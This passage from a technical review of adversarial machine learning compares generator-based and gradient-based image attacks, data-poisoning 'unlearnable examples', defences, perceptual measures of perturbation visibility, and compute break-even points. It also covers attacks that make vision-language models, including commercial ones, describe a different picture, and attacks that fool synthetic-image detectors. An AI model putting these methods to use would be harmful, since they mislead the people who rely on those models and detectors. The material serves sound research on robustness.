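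That mismatch appears on ImageNet, where untargeted PGD at 8/255 left the victim with 36.63% accuracy and class-targeted PGD left it with 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack pushes pictures into a few classes, so the victim learns little from the perturbations. A consistent link between perturbation and label helps the attacker more than maximizing the loss on each picture.

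### Simple patterns can be enough

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) examined the perturbations from several of these attacks and found that they were almost linearly separable. A linear classifier that sees only the perturbations can tell which class each belongs to. A network trained on the corrupted data can therefore learn the perturbations as a shortcut, instead of learning the objects. The paper also found that linearly separable noise generated directly, without attacking any network, worked as well as the optimised perturbations.

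Feng and colleagues' test with perturbations alone fits this explanation. So does the class-wise version of error-minimising noise, which uses only ten perturbations for all of CIFAR-10 and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42%. Huang and colleagues also found that one random pattern per class could prevent useful learning, although stopping training early avoided this.

These findings weaken the argument for a generator. The exact two-level problem is intractable, but an attacker does not need to solve it, because the ε-box contains many simple patterns that a network will learn in preference to real objects. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) goes further by using only linear classifiers to construct its perturbations.

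### What adversarial training undoes

Adversarial training, in which the victim trains on the most damaging perturbations it can find around each picture, is the best-studied defence. Write x′ for an altered picture. If x′ is within ε of the original x, then x is also within ε of x′, so

L(f(x), y) ≤ the largest value of L(f(x′ + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε

The victim is never given x, but lowering the right-hand side also lowers an upper bound on its loss at x. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) prove the corresponding result for whole distributions of images in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. The argument requires the victim to train with a perturbation budget at least as large as the attacker's.

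In Fowl and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy from about 7% to 83.01%. Huang and colleagues measured about 85% for adversarial training against error-minimising noise. Both figures are around ten points below the accuracy of ordinary training on clean pictures. The corruption probably accounts for only a small part of this shortfall, because Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached only 87.3% with clean training data. On ImageNet the defence is less attractive, because it lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91% with no corruption at all.

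Later attacks target this defence. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) points out that error-minimising noise makes the loss low at the altered image but not at nearby images, so an adversarially trained victim model can still learn from the data. Its method instead minimises the loss that remains after the victim has added its own most damaging perturbation.

According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), this method and a successor work only while the victim's training budget is less than half the attacker's. The paper lists another attack, ENTF, that can weaken adversarial training, and claims the best results so far for its own method.

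*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a model adversarially trained on its altered data reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than with the original data. If that difference is in percentage points, the baseline is 96.0%, which probably comes from ordinary training. Part of the drop would then be due to adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy. Adversarial training still recovers much of the accuracy lost to the altered data, but newer attacks leave a larger gap than those of 2021.

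### Augmentation and compression

Ordinary data augmentation does much less. Cutout blanks out part of a picture, CutMix pastes in a patch from another picture, and Mixup blends two pictures and their labels. In the table, the two columns for error-minimising noise come from Huang and colleagues, and the other results come from Fowl and colleagues. All results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

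| Victim's training | Error-minimising noise, per picture | Error-minimising noise, per class | Class-targeted PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.93% | 16.42% | 7.25% |
| Cutout | 19.30% | 14.62% | 8.11% |
| CutMix | 22.40% | 16.19% | 10.09% |
| Mixup | 58.51% | 17.63% | 15.86% |

Only Mixup against per-picture noise made a large difference. Smoothing the pictures raised accuracy on the PGD examples to just 11.94%, and adding random noise left it at 6.55%.

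Compression was far more effective. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested simple compression against twelve attacks and restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average, slightly better than adversarial training. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* confirms that JPEG compression is an effective countermeasure, but reports that its own method and another based on linear separability largely withstand it.

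Comparisons across these papers are only approximate. *APBench* (Qin et al., 2023) introduced a common benchmark because differences in experimental set-up made published results hard to compare. It concluded that existing attacks were inadequate for protecting privacy.

### When some of the training pictures are clean

In all the CIFAR-10 results so far, the attacker alters every training picture. With 5% of the pictures left clean, the victims in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) recovered to between 75.6% and 84.2% accuracy, depending on the attack. The altered pictures may still contribute very little to that accuracy. In Fowl and colleagues' experiment, a victim trained on only a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 82.30%, and adding the other nine-tenths in altered form raised this to only 85.34%.

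An attacker who wants to degrade the whole model therefore has to alter new pictures as they arrive. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) gives this as a reason to train a generator, which can perturb new pictures without another optimisation. Feng and colleagues' perturbations for unseen CIFAR-10 pictures were nearly as recognisable to the victim as those for training pictures (72.98% compared with 78.57%), so a generator's pattern can carry over to new pictures. Huang and colleagues' per-picture error-minimising noise is less convenient here because their method optimises it together with a surrogate. PGD against a fixed surrogate avoids this difficulty because it treats each picture independently, so it can alter a new one without training a generator.

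## Evidence on visibility: human judgements and image measurements

Researchers impose an L-infinity bound partly to keep perturbations too small for people to notice. But perturbations within the same bound vary a great deal in visibility, so a generator could in principle choose ones that are harder to notice than those a gradient attack finds.

Software can measure statistical traces that people cannot see. It may also accept a photograph brightened by 30 steps as an ordinary bright photograph, although people can see the difference when it is beside the original. In *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, Shukla and Banerjee (2023) trained a GAN to alter pictures without a norm bound. They describe the altered pictures as visually similar to the originals, but handwritten 4s and their altered versions formed separate clusters in the discriminator's internal features. This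 discriminator had trained on both kinds of picture, so a detector without that training might do worse.

### Equal norms, different visibility

Changes with an L-infinity norm of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, can be easy or hard to see, depending on the image and the pattern of the change. If an attacker randomly adds or subtracts 8 steps at every pixel of a photograph, the noise shows up as grain in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are almost equal. It is much harder to see in grass, where neighbours may already differ by 40 steps. Brightening the whole sky by 8 steps leaves it smooth, but brightening only a square of it by the same amount creates four visible edges.

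In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured such differences. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until they could just tell the picture from the original, which they could look at again at any time. The analysis covers 42 people who passed attention checks. The table gives some of the median perturbation sizes at which they noticed a change.

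| Picture | Values changed | Size when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values, scattered | 62 steps |
| Cat | 288 red values, around the eyes | 37 steps |
| Cat | All colours in an 8 × 12 rectangle | 35 steps |
| Cat | All colours in a 101 × 101 square | 12 steps |
| Panda | All colours in a 101 × 101 square | 6 steps |
| Panda | All colours in the whole picture | 9.5 steps |
| Panda | Whole picture, FGSM pattern | About 4 steps |

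The first two rows rule out all the Lp norms, not just L-infinity, as measures of visibility. Both perturbations change 288 values by equal amounts, so at any given size they have the same Lp norm for every p, yet people noticed the one around the eyes at a much smaller size. On the panda, changing only a square was more noticeable than changing the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white fur.

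The FGSM figure is the median total change, 1,068,581 steps, divided by the picture's 268,203 values. FGSM changes almost every value by the same amount, so this average is close to the L-infinity norm. A typical participant could therefore see the perturbation at about half the common budget of 8/255, at least when able to switch back to the original.

A second study, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019), measured how visible perturbations were, not just when they became visible. The researchers used six gradient attacks, each at five strengths, to make 360 altered pictures from 12 ImageNet photographs. Eighteen observers saw each picture beside its original and rated the damage from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The L-infinity norm had a correlation of 0.517 with the average ratings, the lowest of 18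 measures, while the L2 norm had a correlation of 0.914.

The low figure partly reflects the mix of attacks. Some, such as Carlini and Wagner's, can change a few values a lot, while FGSM changes almost all values by the same amount. The L-infinity norm would probably predict the ratings better within a single attack, where a larger budget makes the same noise stronger. It is a poor guide for comparing attacks that distribute their changes differently, as a generator and PGD may.

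The L-infinity bound also excludes many changes that people barely notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which can have a large norm. If a picture has a sharp edge between black and white, shifting the picture by one pixel changes some values by the full 255 steps.

### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Papers on attacks often report image-quality measures in place of human judgements. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which falls as the changes grow:

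PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

where r is the square root of the average squared change, in pixel steps. PSNR depends only on the size of the changes, so it ignores where they are and what pattern they form. For pictures of equal size it carries the same information as the L2 norm, which is why the two ranked Fezza and colleagues' pictures identically.

At a budget of 8/255, PSNR cannot be lower than 30.1 decibels, which is its value when a perturbation changes every pixel value by the full budget. If the perturbation changes every pixel value by half the budget, PSNR is 36.1 decibels.

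The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two pictures and averages the results. For one window,

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) · (2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂) · (s + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original window, μ′ and σ′ are those of the altered one, and s is their covariance. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure, and identical windows score 1. The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero.

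The table shows both measures for three made-up windows, calculated with the usual constants. The noise is unrelated to the picture and does not change the average brightness.

| Change | L-infinity norm | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ±8 on an almost flat window (σ = 2) | 8 | 30.1 | 0.51 |
| Random ±8 on a textured window (σ = 40) | 8 | 30.1 | 0.98 |
| +8 everywhere on a flat window with mean 200 | 8 | 30.1 | 0.999 |

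SSIM captures the difference between sky and grass that the other two measures miss. However, it weights the cat's eyes no more heavily than the background, and a small shift in the image lowers its score because it compares windows at the same position.

The two human studies differ on how good SSIM is. SSIM had a correlation of 0.936 with the ratings collected by Fezza and colleagues, but Sen and colleagues found that people noticed different perturbations at significantly different SSIM values, and they advise against using it to define a small change. The first study covered everything from invisible changes to severe damage, so even a rough measure could correlate well with the ratings. The second covered only the threshold of visibility, which matters more to an attacker who wants the perturbation to go unnoticed.

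Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, compares two pictures by passing each through a trained neural network and adding up weighted squared differences between the resulting internal features. A lower value means greater similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS in a human study of seven attacks, each at three strengths. These included L-infinity and L2 attacks and others that distort or recolour the picture. LPIPS based on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how easily people noticed the changes.

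The weakness of LPIPS is that it relies on a network's features, which adversarial examples are designed to disturb. Sen and colleagues tested a simpler distance of this kind, based on the last hidden layer of Inception v3. When participants first noticed a change to a picture of a macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. PGD was attacking Inception v3 itself, so it had changed the network's features much more than the picture's appearance. A study that computes LPIPS with the attacked network could therefore greatly overstate how visible the attack is.

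### AdvGAN's human study

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people could tell AdvGAN's pictures from real ones. They took 100 ImageNet-style photographs of 299 × 299 pixels and trained AdvGAN to make Inception v3 give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, within an L-infinity bound of 0.01. The attack succeeded every time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each original and its altered version for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. Fifty workers made 500 choices and picked the altered version 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

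With 500 choices, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with pure guessing, but also with workers recognising the altered picture in nearly a tenth of the pairs and guessing in the rest.

Xiao and colleagues did not show the workers any pictures from a gradient attack, so their study supports the claim that AdvGAN's pictures were hard to tell from the originals, but not that the GAN was the reason. The small budget may be enough to explain the result. A budget of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale is about 2.5 pixel steps, less than a third of the usual 8 steps. Any perturbation within that bound has a PSNR of at least 40 decibels, whether it comes from AdvGAN, PGD or random noise.

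Sen and colleagues' participants needed about 4 steps to notice FGSM changes to the panda, even with no time limit, which suggests that a gradient attack might also have passed this test. Their PGD result on the macaw is less reassuring, because the median L2 norm corresponds to a typical change of only about 2 steps. Still, switching back and forth between two versions of a picture is a far more sensitive test than a two-second glance. Showing the same workers PGD pictures at 0.01 would have settled whether a gradient attack passes. Including pictures from a generator trained without a discriminator would also have shown whether the realism term in AdvGAN's loss has any visible effect.

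The finding is also limited to the budget tested, because Xiao and colleagues ran no human study at the larger budgets they used on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They say that on MNIST the perturbations "somewhat highlighted" the original digit, which suggests that the changes followed its strokes. This might look more natural than scattered grey noise, but only a comparison with human judges could confirm it.

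### Generated pictures outside the box

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used human judges to compare PGD with a GAN-based attack, but the GAN's images did not have to satisfy an L-infinity bound. They trained the GAN on real digits to generate a new digit with any requested label. The attack then adjusts the GAN's random input until the target classifier misclassifies the image while a second classifier still assigns it the requested label. This search is repeated for each image, unlike a generator trained to output perturbations in one pass.

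Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which guarantee an upper limit on how often any attack within a given budget can succeed. At ε = 0.1, the limits were 35.0% and 5.8%. The GAN succeeded 86.6% of the time against the first classifier and 88.8% against the second. To roughly match those rates, they had to raise PGD's budget to 0.31 for the first and 0.2 for the second, which gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%.

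Annotators found the generated attack pictures harder to spot than the PGD ones. They saw an attack picture beside a randomly chosen real digit and had to say which was the attack. For attacks on the first defence, they identified 92.9% of the PGD pictures and 76.8% of the generated ones. For attacks on the second, they identified 87.6% and 78.2%. If they guessed whenever they were unsure, and half of those guesses were right, they actually recognised about 86% of the PGD pictures and 54% of the generated ones for the first defence, and about 75% and 56% for the second.

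The GAN has this advantage because it isn't held to the L-infinity bound, not because it searches within the bound better. At a budget of 0.31, PGD can turn a black background visibly grey, while the GAN can draw an unusually shaped digit on a clean background. The GAN's digit has no original, so there is no perturbation to measure with the L-infinity norm. If the GAN had to stay within 0.1 of a real digit, the certified limits would apply to it as they do to PGD.

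An attack that leaves the L-infinity box may also produce a picture that no longer shows what the attacker intended, a problem that a small bound largely avoids. Song and colleagues therefore asked five workers to label each generated digit and counted it as a success only if the majority saw the requested digit. When that digit was 1, the majority saw it in only 48.3% of the pictures made against the first defence and 57.3% of those made against the second.

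*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) also studied attacks outside the L-infinity bound, in this case with no norm bound at all, and used a test much like AdvGAN's. Workers viewed pairs for three seconds and preferred the altered photograph 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for another. A score near 50% is therefore possible without a small L-infinity norm.

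### Comparisons at the same budget

In 2025, Niu, Xie and colleagues compared only gradient attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*. Four attacks made on ResNet-50 had average success rates between 64.7% and 82.1% across nine classifiers, but their image quality was almost the same, with PSNR between 28.1 and 28.6 decibels and SSIM between 0.70 and 0.71. Niu and colleagues attribute this similarity to the fixed-size sign steps that all four attacks take. Since an attack's success rate can rise considerably with little change in these quality scores, a generator's higher success rate would be weak evidence about its visibility.

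Shukla and Banerjee report image quality scores for their GAN but none for the FGSM and PGD attacks they compare it with. On MNIST, the GAN's untargeted attacks had an SSIM of 0.85 and a PSNR of 21.7 decibels, and its targeted attacks had an SSIM of 0.78 and a PSNR of 17.1 decibels. The success rates are not comparable either, because the GAN's discriminator is also the classifier under attack and is trained to give the generated pictures the wrong label. PGD is usually run against a classifier that was not trained to do this.

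Baronov and colleagues had mixed results on visible artefacts with GENADA, whose generators train without a discriminator. None of these studies tests a trained generator and PGD on human judges at the same L-infinity budget. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* plots each attack's success rate against how often people spot the altered picture, and the same design would suit this test. If AdvGAN's changes are harder to see than those of a well-tuned PGD, AdvGAN would have a higher success rate against the same classifier at the same rate of human detection.

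## Measurements of cost, and generators used together with gradients

Whether a generator saves computation depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter, because the attacker has to train it first.

### Training time and time per picture

The best-known running times come from the AdvGAN paper, in which Xiao and colleagues measured how long three attacks took to make 1,000 adversarial examples. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, FGSM 0.06 seconds and the optimisation attack more than three hours. AdvGAN's time excludes training its generator.

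AdvGAN saves at most 0.06 milliseconds per picture compared with FGSM, but at least 10.8 seconds compared with the optimisation attack. If the generator took an hour to train, using it instead of the optimisation attack would make up that hour within about 330 pictures, while using it instead of FGSM would take at least 60 million. Xiao and colleagues did not time PGD, but 40 steps need 40 gradients, so a run should take about 2.4 milliseconds per picture, and using the generator instead would make up the hour after about 1.5 million pictures.

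The general rule is

N = T / (t_A − t_G), rounded up

where T is the time needed to train the generator, t_A is the gradient attack's time per picture and t_G is the generator's. N is the break-even point, the number of pictures at which the generator's total time drops to that of the gradient attack.

### A worked case from 2026

Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*. They attacked four detectors, which are classifiers that label a picture as real or AI-made. They compared a generator with two iterative gradient attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, which other researchers had designed to transfer well.

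For a detector called D³, training the generator took 292 seconds per epoch (a pass through the training pictures) and lasted 32.8 epochs on average, for a total of 9,578 seconds, or about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The trained generator then needed 0.0132 seconds per picture, which is 15.77 seconds less than the 15.78 MIG needed. Dividing 9,578 by 15.77 gives just over 607, so the generator takes less total time than MIG for 608 pictures or more.

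| Detector | Training the generator | MIG, per picture | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, per picture | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 9,578 s | 15.78 s | 608 | 5.55 s | 1,730 |
| RINE | 10,074 s | 7.79 s | 1,296 | 2.16 s | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 11,679 s | 8.85 s | 1,322 | 2.35 s | 4,998 |
| GramNet | 2,839 s | 0.37 s | 7,956 | 0.49 s | 5,954 |

GramNet is a small network whose gradients take little compute. Training a generator against it took less than a third as long as training one against D³, but the generator saved only 0.36 seconds per picture, so the break-even point with MIG rose to 7,956 pictures.

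The break-even point also depends on which gradient attack the generator is compared with. If an attacker picks the faster of the two for each detector, the break-even point is between 1,730 and 7,956 pictures, and the figure of 608 no longer applies. Awad and colleagues also trained a separate generator for each combination of detector and source of synthetic pictures. Someone who needed five such generators would have to alter about five times as many pictures to make up for the training time. However, attack success levelled off early in training while picture quality kept improving, so an attacker who cared less about quality could stop training sooner and break even earlier.

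The break-even point is informative only if the attacks are similarly effective. They were when the attacker had access to the detector. The detectors recognised 90.4% of the synthetic pictures before any attack, 0.7% after the generator's attack, 1.6% after MIG and 0.4% after MuMoDIG. The gradient attacks were clearly stronger against detectors that the attacker had not used. Those detectors still recognised 68.0% of the generator's pictures, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG.

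The generator's image quality varied less across detectors than MuMoDIG's. The generator's average PSNR ranged from 32.4 to 37.9 decibels, while MuMoDIG's ranged from 28.2 to 45.1. MuMoDIG's overall average was higher, at 36.4 decibels compared with 34.3, because its changes were very small on two of the detectors.

However, the attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image. MIG and MuMoDIG could change no pixel value by more than 16/255. The generator had no L-infinity bound, only a training penalty on the root-mean-square change. Its root-mean-square change averaged 5.74 pixel steps, the same as MuMoDIG's, but this average would hide a few very large changes. Awad and colleagues describe local artefacts in the worst pictures, such as rings and over-bright patches, which suggests that there were some. The study is therefore good evidence about running time, but it doesn't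 show how well a generator searches the ε-box.

### A generator that supplies the starting point

An attacker can combine the two methods by using a generator to propose a perturbation in a few forward passes, then a gradient attack to improve it for the specific image. Baronov and colleagues' distillation uses the opposite order, running I-FGSM first and then training a generator to imitate it.

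Random restarts involve trying many starting points to find a good one. A trained generator might produce a good starting point on the first attempt, because it has learned from other images.

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a generator called SPARK. They attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attacker alters a source picture so that the model describes a different, target picture instead. Without access to the model, the attacker uses three surrogate encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. The gradient attacks make the altered picture's features resemble the target's, within an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

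SPARK is a looped generator, meaning that it applies the same network several times. It keeps an unbounded number h for every pixel value and updates it at each pass:

h_{k+1} = h_k + G(x, z, tanh(h_k), k), with δ_k = ε · tanh(h_k)

Here x is the source picture, z holds the target's features and k counts the passes. Suppose h starts at 0 for one pixel value and the network adds 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 in successive passes. With a budget of 16 steps, the pixel's change goes from 0 to 10.6, 13.8 and 11.5 steps. The network can correct an earlier move, and tanh keeps every intermediate result within the budget. Training rewards the perturbation after each of four passes and uses no discriminator.

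With four passes through its loop, SPARK succeeded on 53.4% of image pairs, compared with 43.7% for a wider network that used a single pass and about the same computation. Replacing the shared network with four separate ones lowered the success rate to 50.8%, even though the training loss was also lower. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the larger system overfitted to the surrogates.

#### Results alone and as a start

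This comparison averages results over six openly available vision-language models. An attack counts as successful if a language model judge rates the similarity of the descriptions of the altered and target pictures at 0.5 or higher. PRAFAttack is the strongest of the three gradient attacks in the study.

| Gradient steps | PRAFAttack from a random start | PRAFAttack from SPARK's output |
|---|---|---|
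| 0 (SPARK alone) | – | 53.4% |
| 50 | – | 63.4% |
| 300 | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| 600 | 66.8% | 70.2% |

SPARK takes about as much computation as two steps of PRAFAttack, so the two starts in each row use almost the same amount of computation per picture. SPARK alone was weaker than a full run of PRAFAttack, but 50 gradient steps from SPARK's output did slightly better than 300 from a random start.

The lead shrank from 7.4 points at 300 steps to 3.4 at 600, so part of the benefit is speed. It is unclear whether the rest would remain after a longer search. When Shahgir and colleagues pooled 3,000 picture pairs, the improvement at 600 steps was no longer statistically significant for two of the six models. The baseline also uses only one random start. An attacker could split the same 600 steps between two searches and keep the result that scores higher on the surrogates.

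Starting from SPARK's output also helped the other two gradient attacks, raising MPCAttack from 48.5% to 59.9% and M-Attack-V2 from 50.5% to 65.8% at 300 steps. These gains are larger than PRAFAttack's 7.4 points but harder to interpret, because SPARK was trained with PRAFAttack's loss. A version of SPARK trained with MPCAttack's type of loss reached only 41.6% on its own. Starting MPCAttack from SPARK therefore gives it some of the benefit of a better objective as well as a better starting point.

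#### New kinds of picture and a smaller budget

The two parts of the combination are affected very differently by unfamiliar pictures. The table gives success rates for four passes of SPARK and 300 steps of PRAFAttack. ObjectNet is a separate collection of photographs.

| Test pictures | Budget | SPARK alone | PRAFAttack, random start | PRAFAttack, SPARK start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes used in training | 16/255 | 53.4% | 61.6% | 69.0% |
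| New ImageNet classes | 16/255 | 40.8% | 58.8% | 66.6% |
| ObjectNet | 16/255 | 19.9% | 43.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet classes used in training | 8/255 | 22.1% | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| New ImageNet classes | 8/255 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 22.6% |
| ObjectNet | 8/255 | 8.9% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

On ObjectNet at 16/255, SPARK alone succeeded less than half as often as PRAFAttack, but PRAFAttack's success rate rose by 9.0 points when it started from SPARK's output. A perturbation too weak to fool the target can evidently still be a better starting point than random noise. The gradient steps then make up for much of what the generator loses by using the same weights for every image.

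The rows for 8/255 help show whether generators do badly at a small budget because they were trained at a larger one, which the earlier transfer tests left open. For SPARK, training at the right budget made a large difference. The version trained at 16/255 succeeded on at most 5.3% of pairs from familiar classes when Shahgir and colleagues rescaled or clipped its perturbations to 8/255. A version trained at 8/255 succeeded on 22.1%, almost as many as PRAFAttack.

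On ImageNet classes, SPARK's success rate was also closer to PRAFAttack's at the smaller budget, both in percentage points and as a ratio. On ObjectNet, it was about 46% of PRAFAttack's at both budgets. A properly trained generator did not fall further behind the gradient attack as the budget shrank, but it never did better than the gradient attack. Using the generator as a starting point still raised the success rate by about 3 points at 8/255.

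#### The cost of training SPARK

Excluding training, SPARK uses about 1/150 as much computation per picture as 300 steps of MPCAttack. Shahgir and colleagues put training at 1.31 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, enough to run PRAFAttack about 230,000 times with the three surrogates.

They calculate a break-even point for a version of PRAFAttack that uses five surrogates and needs more computation. There, 100 steps from SPARK's output do about as well as 300 from a random start, which saves about 595 trillion operations per picture. The total savings match the computation used for training after about 22,000 pictures. With three surrogates, replacing 300 random-start steps with 50 from SPARK's output saves only about 47 trillion operations per picture, and the same formula gives a break-even point of roughly 278,000 pictures.

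Shahgir and colleagues did not retrain SPARK for the five-surrogate test, yet success on familiar classes rose from 72.6% to 76.2% on the six open models, and from 48.8% to 53.2% on three commercial ones (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). One generator can therefore be used with several gradient attacks, which spreads the computation used to train it over more attacks. The size of the gain depends somewhat on the judge. With a more lenient one, the gain on the open models was 2.9 points instead of 3.7.

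### Generators in adversarial training

Adversarial training also needs many adversarial examples, because the defender alters every batch of pictures before updating the classifier. With seven steps of PGD, each batch takes seven backward passes through the classifier for the attack and one for the update. Xiao and colleagues suggested that AdvGAN could speed this up.

The break-even calculation is different in this setting because the classifier changes after every batch. A generator trained only once would soon be fitted to an outdated version of the classifier, so the defender has to keep training the two together.

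Dong and colleagues also used their learned distributions of perturbations to train classifiers. Fitting a distribution to each picture separately takes about five times as long as PGD training, because each step averages over five random samples. Their two generators reduce this time but still depend on gradients. Each receives the picture and the classifier's gradients at that picture and at its FGSM version, because earlier work had found that generators given only the picture could do poorly.

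The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity bound of 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all six attacks.

| Source of training examples | Clean pictures | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 48.26% |
| Distribution fitted to each picture | 86.89% | 50.56% |
| Generator, explicit distribution | 87.82% | 50.04% |
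| Generator, implicit distribution | 88.00% | 49.81% |

Training with either generator produced a slightly more robust classifier than training with PGD. Fitting each picture separately did better still, so the gain probably comes from training on varied perturbations rather than from the generator itself. Dong and colleagues suspect that a generator of limited size cannot learn the right region for every picture.

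The advantage over PGD also depends on how well the defender tunes PGD training. When Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better-tuned recipe and a larger network, the PGD-trained classifier had 54.20% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, and the two trained with generators had 54.58% and 54.43%.

### Robustness to one generator only

A classifier can learn to resist the attack it trains on but few others. Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on FGSM examples, and it withstood FGSM, but its accuracy collapsed under PGD. The same can happen with a generator that produces only a narrow set of perturbations, because the classifier can learn to handle those while other adversarial examples remain in the ε-box.

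*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) is a good test case because its generator takes neither the picture nor any gradient as input. The generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, which the defender clips to the budget. It learns to increase the distance between the classifier's internal features for clean and altered pictures, while the classifier learns to label altered pictures correctly and keep that distance small. The next table compares the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 8/255.

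| Test | Trained with the generator | Trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| FGSM | 79.99% | 62.64% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |
| AdvGAN | 72.44% | 84.98% |

The generator-trained classifier is 19 points more accurate than the PGD-trained one under seven steps of PGD, 3 points more accurate under 100 steps, and 19 points less accurate under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its accuracy was still falling between 20 and 100 steps of PGD, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy hardly changed over the same range.

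Baytaş and Deb describe the Carlini and Wagner attack as an L2 attack, in which case that row would test a different kind of robustness. The attack may instead have been PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss under the L-infinity bound. Dong and colleagues ran this version of PGD on Mądry and colleagues' released network and measured 46.67%, very close to the figure here. Either way, the steady decline under PGD shows that short attacks overstated the classifier's robustness.

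An ablation suggests that the generator's examples contributed little by themselves. Without the term that keeps clean and altered features close together, accuracy against 20-step PGD fell from 57.50% to 24.55%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it fell from 60.53% to 6.66%.

Testing with a second generator would not have revealed the problem. Baytaş and Deb trained AdvGAN from scratch against each classifier. The generator-trained classifier kept 72.44% accuracy under AdvGAN but only 48.62% under 100 steps of PGD. AdvGAN lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 2.3 points, while 20 steps of PGD lowered it by 41.3. Baytaş and Deb used a public reimplementation of AdvGAN, and a better-tuned version might have lowered accuracy further. Even so, a classifier's resistance to a generator is weak evidence that the L-infinity box around each image is free of adversarial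 examples.

Baytaş and Deb also collected published results for earlier defences that train with generators, and these vary widely. Under 100 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the defence L2L kept 52.12% accuracy and L2L-DA kept 38.39%. Both give their generators the classifier's gradients, so access to gradients does not guarantee good training examples.

A defender who trains with a generator therefore needs to test the finished classifier with strong attacks on each input. PGD should run until accuracy stops falling, with random restarts and with a margin loss as well as cross-entropy. An image should count as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Dong and colleagues scored their classifiers this way, but their six attacks did not include AutoAttack. Their lead of about two points over PGD training is smaller than the difference that can occur between a classifier's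 accuracy under PGD and its accuracy under AutoAttack.
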